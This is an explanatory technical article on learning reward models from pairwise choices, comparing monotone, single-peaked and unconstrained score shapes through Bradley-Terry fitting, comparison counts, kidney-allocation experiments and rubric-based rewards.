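# Are monotone or single-peaked preferences enough for learning reward models from pairwise choices?

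## What a reward model learns from pairwise choices, and what a shape assumption adds

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to each thing an AI system might produce or do, such as a reply to a question, a robot's movement, or the choice of which patient gets a kidney. Developers fit the function to human judgements and then train the system to raise the score. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard step in building chatbots. Some recommender systems use similar functions, as do programs that imitate one person's decisions.

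Most of the judgements are pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. Marks out of ten would carry more information, but *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) cites the psychometric finding that people struggle to put numbers on things yet order them reliably. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so a developer who wants a score for every possible reply has a reason to assume something about the score in advance.

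One such assumption is that the score is monotone in each feature, where a feature is any measurable property of an option. For example, more years of life from a transplant never count against a patient. A weaker assumption is that the score is single-peaked, so it rises up to one best value of the feature and falls beyond it, as when a reply can be too short or too long. The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948 to study group decisions, and political scientists have used them ever since. Both assumptions reduce the number of comparisons needed, but either can be false for a given person. How much harm a false assumption does depends partly on what the comparisons could have revealed without it.

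### From choices to a score

For one person, the data are a list of triples (a, b, r), where a and b are the two options and r is 1 if the person chose a and 0 if they chose b. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) uses this format for kidney allocation, where each option is a patient with a row of features. For a chatbot, the record also includes the prompt, because how good an answer is depends on the question.

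The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write s(a) for the score of option a. Then

P(a chosen over b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Two options with equal scores are each chosen half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better option a probability of 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Alovisetti and colleagues study a general version of the model of choice behind such formulas. Each time a person looks at an option, they perceive its true score plus fresh noise, and they pick the option with the higher total. The option with the higher true score then wins more than half the time. If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, the model gives exactly the logistic formula.

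Suppose a person compares replies of 50, 200 and 800 words that differ only in length, and the replies' true scores are 0, 2 and 1. The person picks 200 words over 50 with probability 0.88, 800 over 50 with probability 0.73, and 200 over 800 with probability 0.73.

Fitting runs the formula backwards. By the method of maximum likelihood, the developer looks for the scores under which the observed choices were most probable, which means minimising

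L(s) = − Σ log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

over all the comparisons. If every option has its own free score, each comparison pushes the chosen option up and the rejected one down, with a force equal to 1 minus the probability that the current scores already give to that choice. A choice that the scores predicted at 0.98 barely moves them. A surprise at 0.1 moves them a lot. The pushes on a single pair balance when predicted and observed frequencies agree, so if the person took 200 words over 50 in 88 trials out of 100, the fitted gap is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

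Giving each option one score requires the gaps between scores to add up, even without an assumption about shape. The gap between 200 and 800 words is 1 and the gap between 800 and 50 words is 1, so the gap between 200 and 50 words must be 2. Any two of the three choice probabilities therefore determine the third. Sixteen options form 120 pairs, but only 15 of the gaps can be set independently. People's choices may not follow this rule. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, no assignment of one score to each option can fit their choices.

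Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fit settles, given enough data, on the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. In their synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by 0.028 on average when the data obeyed the model and by 0.066 when they did not. More data cannot remove all of that larger error. They also say the model suits data in which the chosen and rejected replies arise independently of each other given the prompt, so it may not suit a dataset whose makers produced the chosen reply by editing the rejected one.

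Standard fitting treats a choice as a noisy reading of the judgement a person would reach after considering everything relevant. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) instead treats choices as judgements filtered through limited attention, which raises a further doubt about what the score describes.

### What the choices leave open

The formula depends only on differences between scores. Scores of 10, 12 and 11 for the three reply lengths predict exactly the same choices as 0, 2 and 1, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. For a chatbot, a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the predictions, because people compare only replies to the same prompt.

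The choices do determine the scale of the scores, but only because the person doesn't always choose the same way. Doubling the scores to 0, 4 and 2 would raise the 0.88 to 0.98, which would not match the data. If someone always chose 200 words over 800, and 800 over 50, their choices would reveal only the order, and the likelihood would keep rising as the fitted scores moved further apart.

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), such ambiguity is harmless if every score compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use. An unknown constant doesn't affect which reply to a given prompt scores best, but it can change a lot in a task that ends on success or failure, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves. Adding a positive constant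 to the reward for every time step doesn't change comparisons between equally long stretches of behaviour, but it gives a robot a reason to put off finishing the task.

Comparisons also determine the score gap between two options only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If nobody ever compares a short reply with a long one, adding a constant to every short reply's score fits the data equally well. Pukdee and colleagues defined a graded measure of this connectivity and computed it for four public preference datasets. They fitted a linear score to each dataset and tested all four on the same held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%, followed by SHP at 78.4%, PKU-SafeRLHF at 74.8% and HH-RLHF at 74.0%. SHP produced smaller score gaps than PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, but its comparisons were much better connected to the test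 questions.

The extreme case is an option that appears in no comparison. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each option leaves such an option at the default of zero. To estimate a score for a 400-word reply from choices among replies of 50, 200 and 800 words, the model has to compute scores from features such as length, and the developer has to decide which functions of those features to allow.

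### Monotone, single-peaked and other shapes

Write x for the value of one feature and f(x) for the score as that feature varies, with all else fixed.

- **Monotone:** whenever x < y, f(x) ≤ f(y) (a rising score), or whenever x < y, f(x) ≥ f(y) (a falling one). The straight line f(x) = wx is the simplest case. The curve f(x) = log x, which flattens as x grows, is another.
- **Single breakpoint:** f changes slope or jumps at one value k. A bend has the form f(x) = u·min(x, k) + v·max(x − k, 0), with slope u before k and slope v after it. A jump can be f(x) = 0 below k and f(x) = 1 from k onwards.
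- **Single-peaked:** there is a best value p such that f never falls before p and never rises after it, for instance f(x) = −(x − p)².
- **Multi-peaked:** f has two or more separate local best values, so some x < y < z satisfy f(y) < f(x) and f(y) < f(z). An example is f(x) = −(x − p)²(x − q)², with peaks at p and q.

Every monotone score is single-peaked, with its best value at one end of the range. A score is multi-peaked if some middle value does worse than a value on each side of it, and single-peaked otherwise. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) states this test for rankings. A score with a single breakpoint can be monotone, single-peaked or multi-peaked, depending on its slopes u before the breakpoint and v after it. If u and v are both positive, or v is zero, the score is monotone. If u is positive and v is negative, the score is a tent, which is single-peaked.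 If u is negative and v is positive, the score is a valley, which is multi-peaked because it has a local best value at each end.

Single-peaked preferences can be asymmetric. Under the definition in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2014), a person prefers the option closer to their peak when both options are on the same side of it, but the definition doesn't determine which they prefer when the options are on opposite sides. The person in the reply-length example prefers 800 words to 50, even though 50 is closer to the best length if that is truly 200.

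The valley test also shows how assuming a single peak limits the scores at other lengths. If replies of 50, 200 and 800 words score 0, 2 and 1, a single-peaked score must be at least 1 at 400 words, at most 1 at 1,600 words and at most 0 at 20 words. Without a shape assumption, the same choices put no limits on the scores at 20, 400 or 1,600 words.

All of this requires an order of the options, which the voting literature calls an axis. Conitzer observes that any single ranking is single-peaked on some axis, because the options can always be arranged to fit it. The assumption therefore restricts a ranking only if the axis is fixed in advance, as it is when options are ordered by word count. For a group, *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) requires one axis to fit everyone.

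Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) use "monotonicity" in a different sense in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*. They ask whether training on "y beats z" raises y's score, which is a property of the training method and not of the score's shape along a feature. They prove that, under mild conditions, giving such a comparison slightly more weight does not lower y's score relative to z's, but y's own score can still fall. In a linear example from Fageot and colleagues, y has 1 unit of a feature and z has 2, so training on a preference for y lowers the feature's coefficient and therefore both scores.

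### Counting the rankings that each shape allows

If a person has a strict ranking of 16 values of one feature, such as 16 reply lengths, and answers comparisons without noise, then n comparisons can distinguish at most 2^n rankings, because each comparison has two possible answers.

A monotone score of unknown direction allows 2 rankings, and one comparison between any two values decides which it is.

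Walsh (2015), in *Generating Single Peaked Votes*, shows how to count the rankings that single-peaked scores allow. The lowest-ranked value must be at one of the two ends of the axis, and once it is removed, the same is true of the remaining values. This gives two possibilities at each step until one value is left, so 16 values have 2^15, or 32,768, possible rankings. With three values, 4 of the 6 rankings are possible, and the excluded ones put the middle value last. At least 15 comparisons are needed to tell the 32,768 rankings apart, and Walsh's argument also gives a method that uses exactly 15, which is to compare the two outermost values, put the loser last, and repeat with the rest. Conitzer's procedure first finds the peak by repeated halving, asking at each step which of two neighbouring values is better, and then works outwards. It can take 18 comparisons, but it finds the best value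 after 4, and a developer often needs only the best value.

Without restrictions, there are 16! rankings, about 21 trillion. That number lies between 2^44 and 2^45, so at least 45 comparisons are necessary. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022) showed that the minimum is 46. The question was still open in 2011, when Peczarski's *Towards Optimal Sorting of 16 Elements* reported that the computer scientist Donald Knuth was betting on 45.

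| Assumption about the 16 values | Possible rankings | Comparisons for the full ranking (worst case) | Comparisons for the best value (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone, direction unknown | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-peaked on a known axis | 32,768 | 15 | 4 |
| None | about 21 trillion | 46 | 15 |

A stricter kind of single-peakedness reduces the number of comparisons further. Suppose the person ranks values purely by distance from an ideal point, and the numerical positions of all 16 values are known. The ranking then changes only where the ideal point crosses the midpoint between two values. There are 120 pairs, so there are at most 121 possible rankings, and 7 comparisons are enough to identify the right one. Conitzer shows that the number of comparisons in this case grows only logarithmically with the number of options.

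Real projects would not see savings this clean, because real answers are noisy. A single question about 200 versus 800 words gets the "wrong" answer 27% of the time, and the majority of five independent answers is still wrong about one time in eight. In the analysis by Alovisetti and colleagues, the number of noisy answers needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest gap to be detected, so halving the gap roughly quadruples that number. A shape assumption helps with noise too, because it lets answers about one pair of values provide information about other pairs.

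The count also covers only one feature. With several features, much of what a reward model must learn is how to trade them off, which monotonicity alone doesn't determine. For example, we can know that more years of life and more dependents both favor a patient without knowing how many years outweigh one dependent.

### Where developers state a shape, and where they do not

Shape assumptions are most visible in attempts to model one person's values. In Cousins and colleagues' two-stage model of a decision, the person first edits each feature with a simple rule, and then a fixed rule such as Bradley-Terry combines the results. The editing rules are shapes in the sense above. Participants in an earlier interview study treated a patient's number of dependents as "none or any", which is a jump at one, and a logarithm can represent diminishing returns. Monotone decision rules are a special case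 under stricter assumptions. In robotics, researchers have often written the reward as a weighted sum of hand-picked features of a movement, such as its speed or its distance from an obstacle. Such a sum is monotone in every feature, even if the researchers did not intend that assumption.

Rubrics are a more recent example. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good reply, and an evaluator, often a language model, judges the reply on each one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the criterion scores. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weights cannot be negative, so meeting one more criterion never lowers the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compares several ways of treating criterion scores before averaging them, among them leaving them raw (a straight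 line), converting them to 0 or 1 at a threshold (a jump), and passing them through the logistic function (an S-curve). All three of these treatments are monotone.

A rubric can still favor a best length if one of its criteria is "the reply is about as long as it should be". The reward is then monotone in how well the reply meets that criterion but single-peaked in the number of words. Whether it is plausible to assume monotonicity depends heavily on which features the developer measures.

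Rubric scores also contain more information than choices do. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that the winner of two replies can be worked out from the criterion judgements, but knowing only the winner isn't enough to tell which criteria each reply met. A developer who has only choices must infer each feature's effect from many comparisons, or assume it.

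The reward models behind chatbots mostly don't assume monotone or single-peaked preferences. A neural network takes the text of the prompt and reply and returns a number, and *CDRRM* (2026) describes this function as an opaque black box. The last step of such a network is often linear in an embedding, the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce from the text. That makes the score monotone in each of those numbers, but the numbers themselves can depend on word count in any way. Theoretical work on pairwise comparison typically assumes that the reward function is smooth, according to *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Smoothness limits how abruptly a score can change but puts no fixed limit on the number of its peaks. A large enough network can represent the person who likes 200 words best or someone with five favourite lengths, so which preference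 it learns depends on the data and the details of training.

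## Rewards that only rise or only fall with each feature

When options have several features, monotonicity settles some comparisons but not the trade-offs between features. In Study One of a dataset that Cousins and colleagues use, participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Each patient had 0, 1 or 2 dependents, would gain 1, 2 or 3 decades of life, took 0, 2 or 4 alcoholic drinks a day and had committed 0, 1 or 2 crimes. There are 81 possible patients and 3,240 possible pairs. If dependents and decades count in a patient's favor, and drinks and crimes count against, one patient is at least as good as the other on every feature in 1,215 of the pairs, so a monotone score cannot rank that patient lower. In the other 2,025 pairs, each patient is better on at least one feature, so monotonicity does not settle the ranking and people have to be asked which patient they would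 choose.

Monotonicity determines which option is preferred in 37.5% of pairs here, but that share shrinks as the number of features grows. With ten features of three values each, it would be about 3.5%. Most developers who assume monotonicity therefore also assume something about how the features combine.

### A weighted sum of the features

The most restrictive monotone score is linear: s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_m x_m, with one weight per feature. If the developer first flips the sign of every feature that counts against an option, the score is monotone as long as no weight is negative. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study this class in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, also requiring the weights to sum to 1.

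Under a linear score, the choice between two options depends only on how their features differ, so one answer covers many pairs. If a person chooses a patient with one more dependent over a patient with one more decade to gain, the same answer holds for every pair with those differences, whatever the patients' drinking habits. It also holds for two more dependents against two more decades.

When answers contain no noise, Ge and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed to predict new ones grows only in proportion to the number of features and to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated share of wrong predictions. This guarantee fails under Bradley-Terry noise. In their proof, the data consist of a single, almost tied pair, repeated many times. Each answer is then close to a coin flip, and the number of answers needed to find out which option truly scores higher can be exponential in 1/ε.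 The guarantee holds again if the pairs are well spread out and near-ties are rare enough. The bad case may not matter much to a developer, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal options makes very little difference to the person.

Recovering the weights is harder than predicting choices. Ge and colleagues prove that, for many distributions of pairs, no reasonable number of comparisons is enough, even without noise. For example, if one patient in every pair is better on all four features, every set of positive weights predicts the same answers, so the developer can't learn from them how many decades outweigh a dependent. The problem goes away when the developer can choose which pairs to ask about, and Ge and colleagues give procedures for this with and without noise.

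### A separate curve for each feature

A straight line cannot represent someone who cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. An additive model can, because it replaces each weighted feature with a curve:

s(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_m(x_m).

If every curve is monotone, so is the total.

Developers enforce the constraint in two main ways. Cousins and colleagues give each value of a feature its own number and require those numbers to be in rising or falling order. The fitting procedure picks whichever direction predicts better. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead cuts each feature's range into intervals and fits the rise over each interval. No rise can be negative, and all the rises sum to 1. For the number of dependents, a rise of 0.4 from none to one and a rise of 0 from one to two would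 reproduce the "none or any" rule.

In the formula that Jiang and colleagues give, the sum-to-one rule limits the difference in score between any two options to 1. The Bradley-Terry model turns a gap of 1 into a probability of 0.73, so with this limit the model cannot describe a person who picks the best phone contract over the worst nine times out of ten, although it can still rank the contracts correctly. Multiplying the scores by a free scale factor would fix this.

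They also assume "without loss of generality" that more of each criterion is better. This is harmless for a feature like price, where less is better, because flipping its sign makes more better. But flipping the sign doesn't work for a feature whose best value is in the middle, so they are also assuming monotonicity.

Each answer applies to fewer pairs under an additive model than under a linear score. An answer about one dependent against one decade no longer carries over to two dependents against two decades, and an answer about the first decade gained no longer carries over to the second. Answers do still carry over when the patients' other features change, as long as the two patients match on them, because equal terms cancel. Choosing the questions well can partly make up for this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, fit an additive score after every answer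 and pick the next pair by searching through possible sequences of later questions, to reduce uncertainty over the whole sequence rather than just the next answer.

### One monotone function of all features

The least restrictive option allows any score h, additive or not, that satisfies h(x) ≤ h(y) whenever y is at least as good as x on every feature. Only a non-additive score can let decades of life matter a great deal for a patient without dependents and hardly at all for a patient with two.

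The table shows how much each assumption helps for the Study One patients. Two pairs count as the same question if the assumption forces the same answer to both.

| Assumption, with directions known | Distinct questions among 3,240 pairs | Answered by monotonicity | Left to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 272 | 65 | 207 |
| Additive with monotone curves | 1,200 | 255 | 945 |
| Monotone in all features jointly | 3,240 | 1,215 | 2,025 |

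Under any single score, if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c, so nobody would need to ask all the questions in the last column. Still, the linear model leaves about a tenth as many open questions as the joint one. Most of that reduction comes from assuming how features combine rather than from assuming that the reward only rises or only falls with each feature.

A neural network can represent the joint version. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed curve, the activation function. If all the weights are positive and the activation function never falls, raising an input can never lower the output. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, keep each weight positive by fitting an unconstrained number and using its exponential as the weight. They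 cite a 1997 theorem by Joseph Sill that monotone networks can closely approximate, to any desired accuracy, any bounded, continuous monotone function with bounded slopes.

However, the positive weights in their network push the score strongly towards monotonicity without guaranteeing it. The main experiments use the Swish activation function, x·σ(x), which falls from 0 to about −0.28 as x rises to −1.28, and increases only after that. The missing guarantee probably matters little to the results, since the logistic function, which always rises, performed about as well in their tests.

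The task in those tests is to find the best design in a computationally demanding simulation with several outputs, such as the crash safety of a vehicle, for a person whose trade-offs are unknown. The program alternates between simulating a new design and asking the person to compare the outputs of two designs already simulated. Wang and colleagues train eight networks from different starting points and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty to help choose the next pair. They fit each network with the hinge loss, which penalises a comparison until the chosen option's score is ahead by a set margin. The Bradley-Terry likelihood, by contrast, keeps increasing as the gap grows.

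Wang and colleagues used six design problems with simulated people, each following a fixed formula plus noise. After 10 or 20 comparisons, the monotone networks predicted between 86% and 96% of new choices correctly. A Gaussian process, a standard flexible model with no monotonicity constraint, predicted between 82% and 92%. The networks were ahead on all six problems, by 2 to 12 points. Not all of that advantage comes from monotonicity. When they removed the constraint, the search for a good design got worse but still beat the search that used the Gaussian process. A plain linear score did slightly better than the networks on the one problem where the simulated person's formula was linear, and worse on the other five.

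The constraint helped most visibly when the answers were very noisy. In one run of the vehicle problem, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, while the true scores spanned a range of only about 0.6. The search with the Gaussian process got much worse, but the monotone networks kept finding reasonable designs. The assumption of monotonicity supplied information missing from the answers, and it was correct here because the vehicle formula rises in every output. Four of the other five formulas do too, and the sixth, a sum of squares, does so only where the outputs are not negative. None of the experiments shows how much the constraint hurts when a person's preferences are not monotone.

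A monotone score can have several separate best compromises, even though more of everything is always at least as good. In one of their illustrations, the score rises with each of two outputs, and they look at it only along the line where the outputs sum to 10, so that more of one means less of the other. The score has two peaks along that line. The monotone networks showed both peaks after 15 comparisons, while the Gaussian process took 30.

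### From axioms about choices to a monotone score

So far, the existence of a score has been an assumption. Cousins and colleagues try to derive it from simpler statements about choices. Write H(a, b) for the probability that a person chooses a over b. Their derivation of an additive score uses four axioms:

- Complementarity: H(a, b) = 1 − H(b, a), so the order in which the options appear makes no difference.
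- Weak transitivity: a fixed continuous function f gives H(a, c) from H(a, b) and H(b, c), whatever the three options are.
- Codomain span: for every option a and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, there is an option b with H(a, b) = p.
- Noninteractive compositionality: if b changes one feature of a, c changes a different one, and d makes both changes, then H(a, b) and H(a, c) together determine H(a, d).

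For a countable set of options, complementarity alone guarantees only that H(a, b) can be written as some function of h(a) − h(b), and h need not measure how good anything is. The proof sets h to a different power of 2 for each option, so the difference between two values identifies the pair. If h is 2 for rock, 4 for paper and 8 for scissors, then a difference of 2 means paper against rock, 4 means scissors against paper, and 6 means scissors against rock. The outer function can assign any probability to each difference, including probabilities that form a cycle.

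The first three axioms together give much more. By codomain span, one can travel from any option to another through many tiny steps, each only slightly better than a coin flip. How these steps are grouped makes no difference to the end point, from which Cousins and colleagues conclude that f treats its two inputs alike. A known result about such functions then lets them write f as a sum inside a transformation:

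H(a, c) = σ(σ⁻¹(H(a, b)) + σ⁻¹(H(b, c))).

Here σ is some S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If it is the logistic function, and a is chosen over b with probability 0.73 and b over c with probability 0.73, then a is chosen over c with probability 0.88, as in the reply-length example. If we fix any option b as a reference and define h(a) = σ⁻¹(H(a, b)), the choice probabilities become H(a, c) = σ(h(a) − h(c)), and h is an ordinary score. Singling out the logistic function, and with it the Bradley-Terry model, requires a further axiom from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, under which adding more options does not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two existing ones.

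Adding noninteractive compositionality splits h into a sum of one function per feature. Adding monotonicity, which requires H(a, b) ≤ ½ whenever b is at least as high as a on every feature, ensures that each function never decreases as its feature increases. Monotonicity without noninteractive compositionality gives the joint monotone score of the previous section. If σ⁻¹(H(a, b)) is linear in the feature differences, the result is the weighted sum. A relaxed form of the fourth axiom lets chosen "condition" features change the functions for the other features.

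Cousins and colleagues write that weak transitivity doesn't assume preferences to be "derivable from a single latent utility function", and this is true of the axiom by itself. Someone who always picks paper over rock, scissors over paper and rock over scissors satisfies both complementarity and weak transitivity. If one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first loses to the third. Two losses in a row make a win, and a win followed by a loss leads back to the starting option, which gives ½. A continuous function can pass through all these points, yet no assignment of scores to the three options fits the choices.

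But the claim doesn't extend to Cousins and colleagues' framework. Their theorem shows that codomain span and the other two axioms together produce a single score, which rules out such cycles. They introduce codomain span as a technical condition, but their linear, additive and monotone results all depend on it along with the other two axioms.

It is also false for their data, because each Study One patient has only 80 possible opponents, so most probabilities between 0 and 1 have no opponent to match them. A developer may still find a single score convenient there, but the theorem does not imply one, so using it is an assumption about the participants. Cousins and colleagues say that the axioms describe how a person would ideally decide, and that real choices sometimes violate both transitivity and complementarity.

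### The kidney-allocation experiment

To test the approach, Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 15 participants in Study One and 40 in Study Two. Participants had judged 60 pairs a day over ten days. Removing repeated questions and days with failed attention checks left an average of about 383 answers per person in Study One and 330 in Study Two. Study Two described patients by elderly dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and level of obesity. The tests also included five simulated deciders with 1,000 answers each, which followed rules that people had reported in interviews. One, DM1, gave a point for the larger gain in life years, a point for having any dependents and a point for more than six years of waiting, then added random noise.

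For each person, the researchers fitted the models to a random 70% of the answers, used them to predict the remaining 30%, and repeated this 20 times. Average accuracy was as follows.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model with monotone curves | .90 | .90 | .89 |
| Logistic regression (linear score) | .90 | .89 | .85 |
| Additive model with unconstrained splines | .87 | .84 | .88 |
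| Small neural network | .89 | .86 | .87 |
| Decision tree | .83 | .79 | .82 |

For the real participants, curves were no better than straight lines in Study One and only one point better in Study Two, where the standard deviations were about five points. Curves did better for the simulated deciders, whose rules contain thresholds and logarithms by design. One reason may be that most features in the real data had only three values. A monotone curve through three values has one more free parameter than a line, so there was little curvature to learn.

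The gap between .90 and .84 in Study Two is not evidence that people's preferences are monotone. The researchers judged that all the features affect choices monotonically, so they imposed monotonicity on every curve without testing it. Their comparison includes no version of the two-stage model without this constraint. The spline model also differs from the two-stage model in other ways. On the real data, the two-stage model could let one feature, chosen separately for each participant, change the curves of all the others, which goes beyond an additive score. A penalty also kept these alternative curves close to one another.

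The comparison is cleaner for the simulated deciders, because their rules really were monotone and the two-stage model had no conditioning feature. The constrained model scored .89 and the splines .88, so with 700 answers, knowing the correct shape raised the score by about one percentage point. It would presumably help more with 30 answers.

The fitted curves may be more useful than the accuracy figures. For participant P4 in Study One, the two-stage model's accuracy was .78, compared with .76 for logistic regression and .70 for a decision tree. Its curves show that going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, and that decades of life gained mattered only for patients with no dependents. The logistic regression did not show either pattern. For DM1, the two-stage model recovered the jumps at one dependent and at six years of waiting.

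DM5 was the only simulated decider for whom the two-stage model did not beat the alternatives. DM5 counts the features that favor each patient and picks the patient with more. This rule is monotone, but its choices can form a cycle. For example, three patients rated from 0 to 2 on three features, with higher being better, could have ratings of (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 1). Each beats the next by two features to one, and the last beats the first. No score can reproduce this cycle, so a person's choices can be monotone without following a monotone score.

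### What monotone scores do with a best reply length

None of these experiments included a feature with a known best value in the middle. The reply-length example has one, with true scores of 0, 2 and 1 at 50, 200 and 800 words, so the person prefers 800 words to 200 with probability 0.27. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons, split equally among the three pairs.

First, let the score be linear in the logarithm of length. The lengths 50, 200 and 800 are each four times the one before, so the fitted score must rise by the same amount, t, at both steps. The likelihood is highest when

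σ(t) + σ(2t) = ½ (0.88 + 0.27 + 2 × 0.73),

which gives t of about 0.43. The model then predicts that 800 words beat 200 with probability 0.605. The data contain an overwhelming number of answers to exactly this question, and most of them go the other way. But a single slope has to serve all three pairs, and two of them favor the longer reply. Using the raw word count instead of its logarithm changes the prediction only to 0.56.

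The next model allows any monotone curve. Without the constraint, the best score for 800 words would be lower than the score for 200. The constraint forbids this, so the fit gives both lengths the same score, 1.42 above the score for 50 words. Each is then predicted to beat 50 words with probability 0.81, the average of the true probabilities (0.88 for 200 words and 0.73 for 800). The predicted probability that 800 words beats 200 is 0.50.

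| Probability that | Truth | Linear in log length | Best monotone curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words beat 50 | 0.88 | 0.605 | 0.81 |
| 800 words beat 50 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 800 words beat 200 | 0.27 | 0.605 | 0.50 |
| Average accuracy on new choices | 78% | 63% | 70% |

The accuracy figures assume that the developer always predicts the option with the higher score and guesses at random when scores tie. Noise limits even the true score to 78% accuracy, so a developer who sees 70% and doesn't know that limit could easily mistake the monotone curve for a good model of a noisy person.

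The difference between the two fits matters more when a system is trained to raise the score. The log-linear score has no maximum, so a system trained on it will write 800 words if that is the limit and 3,200 if allowed, although the person already prefers 200 words to 800 nearly three times out of four. The monotone curve scores 200 and 800 words equally, and beyond 800 its only constraint is that it can't fall. The length of the replies then depends on anything else in the score that tends to go with length, such as the number of examples. If that favors longer replies even slightly, the system ends up at 800 words or more, as it does with the log-linear score.

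So a flexible monotone curve no longer favours long replies, but it does not discourage them either. More comparisons would not help, since the fits above already assume an unlimited number. A different feature would help if the same preferences were monotone in it, for example the distance from a best length.

### Rubrics and weighted attributes

The rubric reward in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* is a linear score of the kind Ge and colleagues study. Its features are a language model's judgements, and its weights are non-negative. Passing each judgement through a threshold or an S-curve before weighting it turns such a reward into an additive score with monotone curves.

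Monotonicity is easy to accept for a well-written criterion, because few people would want a reply to meet fewer of the standards they care about. Additivity is more doubtful, because it means that meeting a criterion is worth the same whatever else the reply does. If a rubric for medical advice gives 2 points for a correct dose and 1 point each for a friendly tone, clear headings and a short summary, a reply that meets every criterion except the correct dose beats a reply that meets only that one. A rule that gives no points unless the dose is correct would avoid this. It would still be monotone in every criterion, but not additive.

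A rubric can favor a best length even if no criterion mentions one, as long as one criterion rises with length and another falls. Suppose a judge's rating for detail grows with the logarithm of the word count, and its rating for brevity falls in proportion to the word count. The total

2.16 × log(words) − words / 150

gives exactly the gaps of the reply-length example, with 200 words 2 points above 50 and 800 words 1 point below 200. It has a single peak, at about 325 words. The location of that peak depends only on the ratio of the two weights. A developer who halves the weight on brevity moves it to about 650 words, and a system trained on the new total will write replies twice as long.

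## Rewards with one best value of each feature

A monotone score that rises with length can't penalize an overlong reply, because it never falls as the reply gets longer. A single-peaked score can, but it adds one unknown per feature, the location of the peak. The number of comparisons a developer needs to find that peak depends mostly on what they already know about the options.

### Options that differ in one feature

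Walsh's method ranks n options in n − 1 comparisons if the person answers without noise. It repeatedly compares the two outermost remaining options and ranks the loser below all the others that remain. With replies of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, a person might prefer 800 to 50, then 100 to 800, then 400 to 100, and finally 200 to 400. Those four answers rank the replies, from best to worst, as 200, 400, 100, 800 and 50 words.

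Conitzer's procedure finds the peak first, which takes only 10 comparisons for 1,000 options. Ranking all n options takes up to n − 2 + log₂ n comparisons, with the logarithm rounded up. The table shows how the number of comparisons needed for a full ranking depends on what the developer knows.

| What the developer knows about 1,000 options | Comparisons for one person's full ranking (worst case) |
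|---|---|
| Their exact positions, and that the person ranks them by distance from an ideal point | 20 |
| Their order on the axis | 999 |
| Only another person's full ranking, single-peaked on the same unknown axis | 3,994 |
| Nothing | at least 8,530 |

The first row relies on midpoints. If a person prefers the left of two options, their ideal point is to the left of the options' midpoint, so each answer can eliminate half of the remaining midpoints. In an example from Conitzer, five options have ten midpoints, and three answers are enough to determine the whole ranking.

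The result in the third row holds because one person's single-peaked ranking limits what another's can be. An option lies between two people's peaks exactly when each person prefers it to the other's peak, and they must rank the options between their peaks in opposite orders. The figure of 3,994 comparisons is a worst case, and the average in Conitzer's simulations was about three comparisons per option.

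The logarithmic saving disappears if the positions are even slightly uncertain. Conitzer proves that each person may then have to answer at least half as many questions as there are options. In his proof, the options come in pairs at roughly equal distances on either side of the person, so small errors in position can change which of the two seems closer. Word counts are exact, but a developer who measures formality with another model's ratings may need more than the 20 comparisons in the first row.

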